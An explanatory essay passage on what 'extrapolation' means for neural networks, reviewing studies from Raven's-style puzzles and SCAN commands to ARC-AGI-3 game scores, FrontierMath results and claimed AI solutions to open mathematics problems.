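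The failure on the colour of shapes resembles Marcus's even-number task. In the training puzzles for that test, the colour of shapes either stayed the same or varied at random as a distraction. A network could ignore shape colour without doing worse in training, and nothing in the data indicated that it would matter later. Barrett and colleagues think that a person who could apply a relation to the colour of lines could almost certainly apply it to the colour of shapes. They add that people have limits too, and might not know, for example, what "in exactly one of the two" means when applied to size. In informal tests, experienced people scored above 80 per cent, but people new to such puzzles often could not answer all of them.

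A change in training that helped the network with new combinations did not help it with new values. In a second version, the network also had to predict which relations, objects and attributes each puzzle used. Its accuracy rose from 41.9 to 56.3 per cent on new pairs of triples and from 27.2 to 51.7 per cent on new pairs of attributes, but fell slightly, from 17.2 to 15.5 per cent, on shades and sizes above the training range.

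Progress on ordinary puzzles did not help with new values either. *Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices with Multi-Layer Relation Networks* (2020) reports a network that solved 98.0 per cent of the ordinary puzzles but 14.9 per cent of those in the extrapolation test, although its designers had tuned it only for the ordinary ones. The survey *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2022) found that no method was best on all the tests.

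The extrapolation puzzles use the same relations as the interpolation puzzles. Barrett and colleagues therefore suggest that the network may have failed to perceive the new shades and sizes correctly, and so never reached the step of applying the relation to them.

### Comparing sizes within a problem

Webb, Dulberg and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Representations that Support Extrapolation*, tested a remedy for this on visual analogies of the form "A is to B as C is to D". The pictures show a green square that varies in size, brightness and position, with 42 levels of each. In every problem only one attribute changes, by the same amount from C to D as from A to B. The network chooses D from seven options, so guessing is right about 14 per cent of the time. Webb and colleagues trained the network on levels 1 to 7 and tested it on five further regions, the last covering levels 36 to 42.

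One part of the network, the encoder, turns each picture into a list of numbers. Before the next part compares the pictures, the method normalises each of these numbers across the four pictures of the problem. It subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation, a measure of their spread. Suppose that one number simply records the level of size:

| Problem | Levels of A, B, C, D | After subtracting the average | After dividing by the spread |
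|---|---|---|---|
| Training region | 1, 3, 4, 6 | −2.5, −0.5, 0.5, 2.5 | −1.39, −0.28, 0.28, 1.39 |
| Furthest region | 36, 38, 39, 41 | −2.5, −0.5, 0.5, 2.5 | −1.39, −0.28, 0.28, 1.39 |
| Sizes six times as large | 6, 18, 24, 36 | −15, −3, 3, 15 | −1.39, −0.28, 0.28, 1.39 |

The part that compares the pictures would then receive the same numbers in all three cases, so none of its inputs would be outside the training range.

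This is not guaranteed to work, because the encoder was also trained only on small, dim squares in one corner. If it responded irregularly to larger squares, normalising its output would not correct this. Webb and colleagues found that training with normalisation led the encoder to arrange the squares roughly in a straight line by level, and that this arrangement continued into the untrained regions. They had expected normalisation to affect the encoder too, but they stress that it was far from obvious beforehand that this would help in those regions.

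| Normalised over | Training region | Next region | Furthest region |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four pictures of one problem | 99.1% | 77.0% | 61.6% |
| The same picture in four different problems | 83.4% | 56.1% | 46.3% |
| Five pictures in a row, mixing two problems | 55.3% | 41.5% | 31.6% |
| Nothing | 94.8% | 23.9% | 16.7% |

The middle two rows are controls, which show that normalising over a small group is not enough and that the group has to match the structure of the problem. Even the best version lost more than 20 points in the next region, and it scored 48.7 per cent when sizes and distances were six times as large as in training.

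In another test, a network had to predict the next picture of a square that was moving and changing size. Training squares were at most 13 pixels wide, and test squares were up to 31. Normalisation cut the average error from 0.0675 to 0.0056. Because normalising removes the actual size, the researchers had to put the average and the spread back in before the network could draw its prediction, and the method would be useless for a task such as "choose the square wider than 20 pixels". Normalisation is a bias that matches the task, like the built-in minimum in Xu and colleagues' graph networks. The designers knew that only relative size matters in an analogy and which pictures belonged together.

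### School mathematics

Larger numbers and more numbers can each make a mathematics problem harder, but in different ways. In *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models*, Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019) generated two million training questions for each of many types of school problem, from rounding to differentiation. They counted an answer as correct only if every character was right, so guessing almost never works when the answer is a long number but often works on true-or-false questions.

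The best network, a transformer with 30 million weights, correctly answered 76 per cent of new questions within the training range and 50 per cent of those beyond it. The second figure covers only some types of question, so the two are not directly comparable. The networks could round, add and subtract numbers larger than any in training, and could compare more numbers at a time. They failed completely at adding up more numbers than in training. Saxton and colleagues suspect that the networks had learned to add all the numbers in parallel instead of keeping a running total.

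The networks also failed on problems within every trained range, and neither the size nor the number of the integers predicts these failures. Training included sums of up to ten integers, and the networks could add long lists of large ones. But when asked for 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1, both the transformer and a recurrent network answered 6. One transformer correctly answered "Calculate 17 * 4." with 68, but gave 69 when the full stop was missing.

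Saxton and colleagues also gave the transformer 40 questions from British exams for 16-year-olds. It answered 14 correctly, equivalent to a grade E. A few questions were of a kind missing from the training set, such as rearranging a formula to make k its subject. The score also covers familiar kinds, such as simultaneous equations, so it is only weak evidence about new kinds of task.

### "Jump twice"

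Many new sentences are just new combinations of familiar words. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands made from 13 words, to test networks on such combinations. The network has to translate each command into actions, so "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP and "jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP. An answer counts only if the whole sequence is right, so a lucky guess is very unlikely except on the shortest commands. Lake and Baroni tried 180 recurrent network designs.

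| Commands left out of training | Best accuracy on them |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8% |
| All longer commands containing "turn left" | 90.3% |
| All longer commands containing "jump" | 1.2% |
| All that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |

In the "jump" test, the training set included "jump" alone many times, along with commands such as "walk twice" and "run twice", but never "jump twice". By Marcus's definition, "jump twice" is inside the training space because both words occurred in training, so his proof does not predict the network's failure on that command.

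Lake and Baroni explain the contrast with "turn left" by pointing out that the action LTURN also occurs in the translations of "walk left" and many other commands. The network therefore had plenty of practice at combining LTURN with other actions, while JUMP occurred only by itself. In the network's internal representations, the command closest to "run" was "look", with a similarity of 0.73 out of a maximum of 1. The closest to "jump" was "run", with only 0.15, so the network had not learned to treat jumping as an action like running.

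With 8 longer "jump" commands in the training set, accuracy on the remaining ones was 38.3 per cent, rising to 77.8 per cent with 16 and 88.4 per cent with 32. A learner that had found the rule for "twice" would not need these extra examples. Even the successful networks made odd mistakes, and one correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) reports considerable generalisation when a test recombines words that had all occurred in varied contexts. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), the researchers who ran that test still concluded that the networks had not learned to combine meanings by rule. It also reports that convolutional networks later did better but made unsystematic errors. *Compositional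 generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) describes a recurrent design that improved substantially by processing word order separately from word meaning.

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, solved the "jump" test with a standard transformer by dividing its training into short episodes. In each episode, the network receives some example commands with their translations, then a new command to translate. The meanings of the words change between episodes, so the network cannot succeed by storing the meaning of "jump" in its weights. Instead, it practises finding the meaning in the examples and combining it with "twice". This is called meta-learning, because the network learns how to learn from examples.

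The error rate on the "jump" test fell from 99.27 per cent with ordinary training to 0.22 per cent. But the network still got every answer wrong on commands that needed longer action sequences than those in training.

Lake and Baroni also compared a transformer trained in this way with 25 people on an invented language. After 14 examples, people translated 80.7 per cent of new instructions correctly, and the transformer 82.4 per cent. For answers of two symbols, guessing would be right 2.8 per cent of the time. Lake and Baroni had deliberately included typical human errors in the training data, about as often as people made them, which makes the closeness of the two scores less impressive. But when the transformer gave its best answer to each instruction instead of a random sample, the model from the most successful of ten training runs got everything right.

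No training episode used the rules of the test language, so the transformer had to work them out from examples. These rules came from the same family as the training rules, which repeated and rearranged the meanings of neighbouring words. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works only when a new episode resembles the training episodes, though the command within it can be unlike the examples provided. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports a similar success, in which a network trained on many tasks handled new combinations of colours and animals.

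### Written reasoning on strings of letters

Language models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested whether this helps with unfamiliar problems. They trained language models from scratch to apply two operations to strings of letters. "Rotate" moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so ABCD becomes NOPQ. "Shift" moves the first letter to the end, so ABCD becomes BCDA. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the model writes the intermediate result before the answer.

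The models were right every time on new strings that used pairs of operations seen in training, but they almost never got both the steps and the answer right when the pairs were new.

| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Steps correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| rotate–shift, shift–rotate, shift–shift | rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
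| rotate–shift | shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |

In the last row, the answer is right only because the order of these operations makes no difference. The model wrote the steps for the pair it was trained on, which produce the same string. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models copy the most similar pattern from training and that their apparent reasoning is a "brittle mirage".

The results show that written steps can be wrong when the answer is right. They are weaker evidence that such models cannot combine operations, because the training sets contained so few pairs. In the first row, whenever one of the two operations was "shift", the other was "rotate", so a model that always follows "shift" with "rotate" makes no errors in training. Similarly, a network that always ends its answer with 0 makes no errors on that digit when trained only on even binary numbers. By contrast, SCAN's random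 split had thousands of different commands, and even recurrent networks combined familiar parts almost perfectly on it.

Zhao and colleagues also trained models on "rotate" alone and tested them on "shift", where they scored 0 per cent. If the question only names the operation, no learner could do better, because examples of rotated letters don't show what "shift" means. Lake and Baroni's transformer could work out new rules because each episode contained examples of them.

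The models generally stopped failing once examples of the missing pairs made up about 15 in every 100,000 training examples. Zhao and colleagues see this as a sign that the models depend on similar patterns in the training data. But the models could hardly have learned to apply an operation to so many strings from so few examples unless they already had most of the skill.

Model size alone does not seem to explain these results, at least up to 14 billion weights. The models trained from scratch ranged from 62,000 to 3 billion weights and behaved alike, and Zhao and colleagues found similar trends when they fine-tuned two existing models, with 8 billion and 14 billion weights, on the same kind of data. The narrowness of the training data is a better objection to the results than model size. A model trained on only two operations on letters has no examples from which to learn that operations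 can generally follow one another in any order. The fine-tuned models had earlier been trained on broader data, but their fine-tuning may have taught them the same narrow pattern.

The paper also offers a theorem, which bounds the error on test problems by

training error + 2B × (distance between the training and test distributions) + a term that shrinks with more data.

B is the largest possible error on one example, and the distance is the total variation distance that Cen and colleagues used, which runs from 0 to 1. If the test problems are entirely outside the support, the distance is 1 and the bound is at least 2B, which is uninformative because the error can never exceed B. The theorem limits how badly a model can do under a small shift but does not predict failure under a large one. It also has no term for the model's flexibility, so a function that memorises its training examples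 and returns zero elsewhere would break the bound even with no shift.

Zhao and colleagues cite other work from 2025 with more favourable results. Yao and colleagues found that written steps partly improve performance outside the training distribution, and Wang, Chang and Wu found that training on finer steps improves it substantially. Abedsoltan and colleagues found that transformers with written steps generalise to new tasks that share a structure with the training tasks, but struggle when the numerical settings fall outside the training range.

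### Strategies and related tasks

*OMEGA* (2025) divides generalisation in mathematics into three types. Exploratory generalisation means solving harder problems of a familiar kind, such as Zhang and colleagues' word problems with more operations. Compositional generalisation means combining skills learned separately, and transformative generalisation means finding a strategy that the training problems did not require. The paper cites Margaret Boden's 1998 article on creativity, which makes a similar distinction between combining familiar ideas, exploring a way of thinking and transforming it.

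*OMEGA* fine-tunes pretrained models, so the researchers control only the fine-tuning problems. A strategy missing from these problems can still be common in the pretraining text, so a fine-tuned model that uses it may be recalling it. Failure to use it is still informative, because earlier exposure should only have helped. Zhao and colleagues summarise the finding as a failure to integrate learned skills or adapt them to novel or creative tasks.

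Ousherovitch and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks*, approach a new task by starting from a familiar one, which they call the anchor, and applying a change that their method has learned by comparing pairs of training tasks. In their main example, a network has learned the paths of cannonballs fired at speeds between 30 and 60 and has to predict the path at 65. The method takes the path at 60 and applies the change "5 faster", which it has practised on pairs such as 50 and 55.

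The network has to learn how the effect of a change depends on the anchor, so the method cannot simply copy the earlier change. Suppose for simplicity that the distance travelled is the square of the speed. Going from 50 to 55 then adds 525 to the distance, but going from 60 to 65 adds 625. In general, adding 5 to a speed a adds 10a + 25. The anchor 60 and the change of 5 both occurred in training, but never together in this direction. The method therefore turns a new value into a new combination of familiar parts, as Netanyahu and colleagues had done for single inputs.

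The largest change between two training speeds is 30, so a single familiar change can lead from 60 to 90 at most. Reaching 150 would take either a change that never occurred in training or several changes in a row, whose errors would add up. The network must also be able to handle this kind of new combination, and networks often fail on new combinations.

Ousherovitch and Wang apply the same idea in two other settings. To predict a polynomial of degree 9, the method starts from one of degree 8 and adds a term. To predict sin(x²), it starts from x² and applies the sine. They also build it into the fine-tuning of language models, and report that it substantially outperforms existing methods throughout. The method works only if the new task is related to a known one by a familiar kind of change, and someone or something identifies a suitable anchor. Without a description of the task, the method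 has to infer both the anchor and the change from a few examples.

### One word for four kinds of novelty

The term "extrapolation" best fits new values, because these can be ordered and lie at some distance from the training range. In Webb and colleagues' experiment, accuracy fell as that distance increased. Networks with standard designs mostly failed on new shades and sizes, though some could add larger numbers. The most successful remedy removed the new absolute values.

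New combinations have no comparable distance from the training set. "Jump twice" is no further from "jump" than "walk twice" is from "walk". Networks ranged from almost always failing on new combinations to handling them almost perfectly, depending on how many other combinations the training set contained and whether training gave them practice in recombining parts.

Networks could follow a new rule when the problem included examples of it and the rule belonged to a family they had practised. If a problem neither shows nor explains its rule, we can't learn anything about the learner from its failure. There is much less evidence on new kinds of task, and it suggests that networks trained only on narrow data do badly on them. ARC-AGI, a collection of grid puzzles that each have their own rule, tests more varied kinds of novelty, but most of the models tested on it have unpublished training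 data.

The boundaries between the four also depend on how a researcher describes the problem or how the network represents it. Ousherovitch and Wang call the path of a projectile under stronger gravity a new task, but it could equally be described as a new value of gravity. A triple that Barrett and colleagues left out of the training set is a new rule if the network represents "progression in the colour of shapes" as one unit, or a new combination if it represents progression, colour and shape separately.

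Calling all four "extrapolation" can mislead, because a network that succeeds at one may fail at another. Predicting the relations in a puzzle helped Barrett and colleagues' network with new combinations but not with new values, and the transformer that mastered "jump twice" got every longer sequence wrong. Anyone claiming that networks can or cannot extrapolate therefore needs to state what was new in the test and what the training set contained.

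## Frontier models, whose training data are unpublished

Applying any of the earlier definitions of "outside the training data" requires access to that data. The training range depends on the largest trained value, the training space on which feature values occurred, and the convex hull on the coordinates of every example. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish the training sets of their most capable models, known as frontier models, so outsiders cannot check any of these.

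Publishing the training data would only partly show whether a test question falls outside it. A search would find copies of the question, but it could easily miss a question on another subject that the same method solves, and researchers have no agreed measure of how close two such questions are. Developers also train a model on material that was never public, such as problems that other models generated and the model's own successful solutions.

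Two of the definitions would be of little use even with full access to the training data, because they put all or nearly all new questions on the same side of the boundary and so cannot explain why a model answers some and fails on others. Nearly every question put to a language model is inside the training space as Marcus defined it in 1998, and every new passage is outside the convex hull of the training data if passages are encoded as binary vectors.

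### Substitutes for the training set

Researchers therefore look for problems whose answers are unlikely to be in the model's training data. One option is a private test set, which its owners do not share with developers. This helps keep the test problems out of the training data, but the model may still have been trained on similar ones. Testing a frontier model also usually means sending the problems to its developer's computers, so some may leak.

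Another option is to test the model on problems written after its training ended. If training finished in June, the training data cannot include a problem written in July, but they may include hundreds that can be solved by the same method.

Open research problems offer a stronger guarantee, because the training text cannot contain a solution that nobody has found. But it can contain partial results, and unpublished work may reach a developer in other ways. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, mathematicians who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. How much of the solution the model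 had to find depends on who is right, and outsiders cannot tell that from the proof.

### Chollet's degrees and Hassabis's ladder

Two well-known scales grade novelty without reference to a training set. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet distinguished local, broad and extreme generalisation. His example of local generalisation is "tolerance to anticipated perturbations within a fixed context". A system with broad generalisation can "handle a broad category of tasks and environments without further human intervention". Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new kinds of task, and Chollet is most interested in a version covering "the space of tasks and domains that fit within the human experience". He compares the three degrees to a person's skill at one task, a broad cognitive ability, and the general factor that psychologists infer from correlations between scores on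 different mental tests.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, divides creativity into three ascending levels, "interpolation, extrapolation, and invention". Budd and Scarfe (2026), in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, trace this ranking to a 2023 panel at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. As the writer Raymond Uzwyshyn paraphrases it, interpolation stays within existing data, extrapolation goes beyond familiar patterns but keeps to the rules of a field, and invention moves into unexplored areas. The usual example of extrapolation is move 37, a move by DeepMind's program AlphaGo that surprised experts in a 2016 match of the board game Go. For invention, Hassabis asks whether a system could have invented Go, or found relativity with the information Einstein had. In an interview published by CMSWire, he said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would require "coming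 up with a breakthrough conjecture" as well as solving one.

The same success can rank differently on Hassabis's ladder and Chollet's scale. AlphaGo learned partly from games against itself, so a move that astonished people may have resembled many in its own training games. On Hassabis's ladder, the move is extrapolation because it went beyond human play. Chollet's classification depends on how much the system and its developers had prepared for the task. By his standard, a model that solves a problem no person has solved may still show only local generalisation if its developers had trained it on thousands of problems of the same kind.

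### Practice puzzles by the million

Chollet designed ARC-AGI to make that sort of preparation difficult. In the first version, from 2019, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the official test puzzles are private. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent of them. In 2024 the best entry reached 53.5 per cent with test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights using the examples in the test puzzles.

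In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes how developers can prepare a model for private puzzles they have never seen. They ask a model to generate puzzles like the public ones and solve them, use a program to check the solutions, and train the model on the reasoning behind the correct ones. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles. If the private puzzles are similar to the public ones, they will lie close to puzzles the model has practised. The foundation believes something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and its successor ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it.

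The foundation's evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3. Models receive the puzzles as grids of digits, and the foundation's prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. Yet Gemini 3's written reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours that ARC-AGI uses for those digits. Its training data must have included ARC-AGI material, although this doesn't show how much, or whether that material accounts for the model's scores.

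Small models with known training data show how well a model can perform after training on only a narrow family of puzzles. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports a transformer with 75 million weights, trained from scratch on ARC data alone. Given two attempts at each puzzle, it solved about 76 per cent of the public evaluation set. Vakde, discussing his own small model in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, writes that the training puzzles contain every concept the evaluation puzzles need. Many ARC-AGI-1 puzzles therefore seem to require new combinations of familiar concepts. The public set is a weaker test than the private one, since designers can tune their models to it. Cognizant's model also solved only about 17 per cent of ARC-AGI-2, which requires longer chains of reasoning.

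### Games without instructions

The foundation responded by making the private problems differ from the public ones. ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games, of which 25 are public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win, and later levels combine mechanisms from earlier ones.

The designers avoided resemblances to existing video games and checked the new games against one another. They considered two games too alike if a single program could solve both and was at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate programs combined. If the separate programs had 200 lines each, the joint program would have to be 200 lines or fewer. This test defines novelty without reference to a training set, but only relative to the other games in the collection. The private games use a wider range of mechanisms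 than the public ones, with limited overlap.

The score for each level is the human baseline number of actions divided by the model's number, squared. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes one fifteenth of the score, so a model that matched the baseline on the first level of every such game and got no further would score 6.7 per cent. At the benchmark's release in March 2026, the best frontier model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent.

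The ARC Prize Foundation states that people can solve 100 per cent of the ARC-AGI-3 games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed every level. This does not imply that an ordinary person can complete all the games. The foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study with 458 participants.

In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported very different scores for GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. Under the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

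| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The weights and the games were the same in both columns. Preserving more of the model's reasoning did not make the games more similar to the training data, so many of the failures under the Standard harness must have a cause other than the games' distance from that data. A player who forgot everything except her notes after each move would also do worse. OpenAI may also have trained Astra under conditions more like those of the Provider Adapter, which would make the Standard harness itself unfamiliar.

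Low scores on this test are therefore weak evidence that a game is beyond a model's ability to generalise. OpenAI had made this argument about its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With its reasoning retained and its conversations condensed, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no model on the leaderboard had passed the first. But the harness does not account for all the progress since March. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to the popular comparison between Astra's 99.9 per cent and Sol's 7.8 per cent, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra's score on that harness is 62.7 per cent, still eight times Sol's.

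Under the Provider Adapter, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions on 96 per cent of levels than the median person who completed the level, so it did not win by trying every possible action. In its notes, Astra recorded the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and its plans, using a compact notation of its own. However, the action count includes only moves in the game, so Astra could consider any number of possibilities in its reasoning without affecting its score.

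### Problems with and without known answers

FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, and its Tier 4 consists of research-level problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's Tier 4 score as 98 per cent, while Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* gives 97.6 per cent. OpenAI describes this result as reaching the test's ceiling.

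Every Tier 4 problem has a known solution, so known methods are enough to solve it. They may not be enough for an open problem. OpenAI also credits Astra with helping to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

Claimed solutions to open problems are harder to assess, because there is no known answer to compare them with. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of problems, most of them produced by an unreleased model. It withdrew three the next day because a sign error invalidated an argument they all depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI revised 14 others.

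Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that, at the end of November, about 42 per cent of the main results had a formal proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Such a check rules out faulty steps, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. Andrew Sutherland, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the majority without a Lean proof.

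The success rate is also uncertain. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. If each of the 372 groups covers one problem, the model produced a claimed result for about one problem in eleven. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, but it has not done so. Without them, nobody outside OpenAI can compare the solved and unsolved problems to see why the model succeeded on some and not others.

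### Have these tasks come inside the range?

On one reading of these results, frontier models still work only within their training data, which have grown to include the tests. Pretraining on a large share of the world's writing teaches a model the methods, and practice on generated problems teaches it to combine them. The model can then attempt a new problem by trying many combinations and discarding those that fail, and no single step of the solution has to be new to it.

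The pattern of successes fits this account. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate work in a field if the underlying model knows enough about the field and answers can be checked exactly. Games with a winning condition and mathematics with verifiable answers both meet the second requirement. The paper concludes that the models' reasoning ability is tied to what they know, whereas human reasoning is not. This contrast seems overstated, since a person who has never studied algebraic geometry will not prove new theorems in it.

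Chollet, who helped write the paper, had been more dismissive in 2024. The Decoder reported that he described systems such as GPT-4o as applying memorised patterns, which works "until you introduce any amount of novelty". By April 2026 *ARC-AGI-3* credited reasoning models with some ability to adapt to tasks further from their training data, but judged them far from capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation". ARC Prize's September post, which Chollet reviewed before publication, calls Astra's results "meaningful progress towards generalization" but says the foundation does not claim the model is AGI. It also notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the world.

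No result could refute the coverage reading in its general form, because its defenders can explain any success by saying that the hidden training data must have contained something similar, and any failure by saying that they did not. Calling any success interpolation after the fact has the same fault, except that it relies on an unspecified space instead of unpublished data. Marcus's position is also weak in this way. He said in 2025 that generalisation tends to break down "far enough" from the trained examples, but he names no distance at which a model should fail, so Astra's scores do not contradict him.

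A narrower version of the claim could be proved false. If models need dense practice on puzzles like the public ones, they should do badly on private games with different mechanisms. Astra did well on such games, which counts against this version. Its defenders could reply that OpenAI may have generated a much wider variety of games between March and September. *ARC-AGI-3* calls training on look-alike games a form of overfitting and limits the official leaderboard to systems without special preparation, but outsiders cannot inspect Astra's training data to confirm that it qualifies. OpenAI could settle the matter by training the same model with and without generated games and comparing the scores. Zhang and colleagues ran controlled experiments of this kind on a small model.

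Including search in the account also changes the meaning of "inside the range" to "made of familiar parts", which is close to Marcus's training space. Suppose a model knows 100 kinds of step and a proof takes 20 of them. There are 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰, possible sequences, so the model can practise only a tiny fraction of them, even if it has practised every kind of step. But "jump twice" was also made of familiar parts, and Lake and Baroni's early networks almost always failed on such commands. Familiar parts therefore can't explain by themselves why Astra finds the right combination.

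### Is solving an open problem extrapolation?

On the other reading, a model that solves a previously unsolved problem has extrapolated in every sense that matters, because neither its training text nor any other text contained the answer. People want to know whether models can extend human knowledge, and that doesn't depend on whether a proof lies inside the region covered by the training examples, just as mathematicians don't judge a colleague's new theorem by whether it lies inside the region covered by what she has read.

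Anyone who adopts this reading has to decide whether a new proof made entirely of known steps counts as extrapolation. Every proof in Lean consists of permitted steps from axioms and earlier theorems, so if known steps disqualify a proof, no formal proof by a person or a machine has ever been an extrapolation. If they don't, the standard is too easy to meet, because a pocket computer can instantly multiply two randomly chosen 50-digit numbers whose product nobody has ever computed.

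A result must therefore be more than new. One possible standard is that specialists had seriously tried the problem and the usual methods had failed. This is reasonable for judging a discovery, but it measures difficulty rather than distance from the training data. It also requires knowing who tried, since a problem can remain open because hardly anyone has worked on it. Infobae reports that several mathematicians think some of the questions in OpenAI's manuscripts are so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that nobody at the company is likely to have thought of them.

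Those mathematicians suggested that the model itself generates the problems. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. If they are right, the model would have begun to do part of what Hassabis requires for the third rung, though a narrow technical question is far from a breakthrough conjecture.

Specialists could also ask whether a proof contains an idea that is new to them and useful elsewhere. This would distinguish a new method from a long search through old ones, but they have to understand the proof first. Information Age's article describes a mathematician who could not make sense of the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Lean can certify that such a proof is correct without showing what is new in it.

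### The same tests for Einstein

Under the coverage reading, someone could also call Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity interpolation, on the grounds that it combined ideas already in circulation. Hendrik Lorentz had published the equations that relate measurements by observers in relative motion. The principle that uniform motion makes no difference to the laws of mechanics goes back to Galileo, and Maxwell's theory gave a fixed speed for light. No historian could refute the claim, because nobody can list everything Einstein had read, heard and thought about.

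Requiring new steps does not help either, because Einstein's derivation of special relativity used ordinary algebra and his equations matched Lorentz's. Unlike Lorentz, he did without the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, and concluded that observers in relative motion can disagree about whether two events happen at the same time. His achievement was choosing which assumptions to keep and which to give up. Anyone who counts this as going beyond the known but dismisses a model's proof as recombination has to explain the difference.

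People and models still differ in how much preparation they need, a difference Chollet's scale was meant to show. The participants in ARC Prize's study had no practice at the games, while Astra's preparation is unknown. Hassabis's question about relativity suggests a test in which the model's preparation would be known. Researchers could train a model only on text written before 1905, give it the experimental results of the time and see whether it proposes that simultaneity depends on the observer. They could search the training text for anyone who had already suggested this, including Henri Poincaré, who questioned absolute simultaneity in 1898. Too little text may survive to train a capable model, and the researchers would have to exclude later prefaces and footnotes that reveal the answer.
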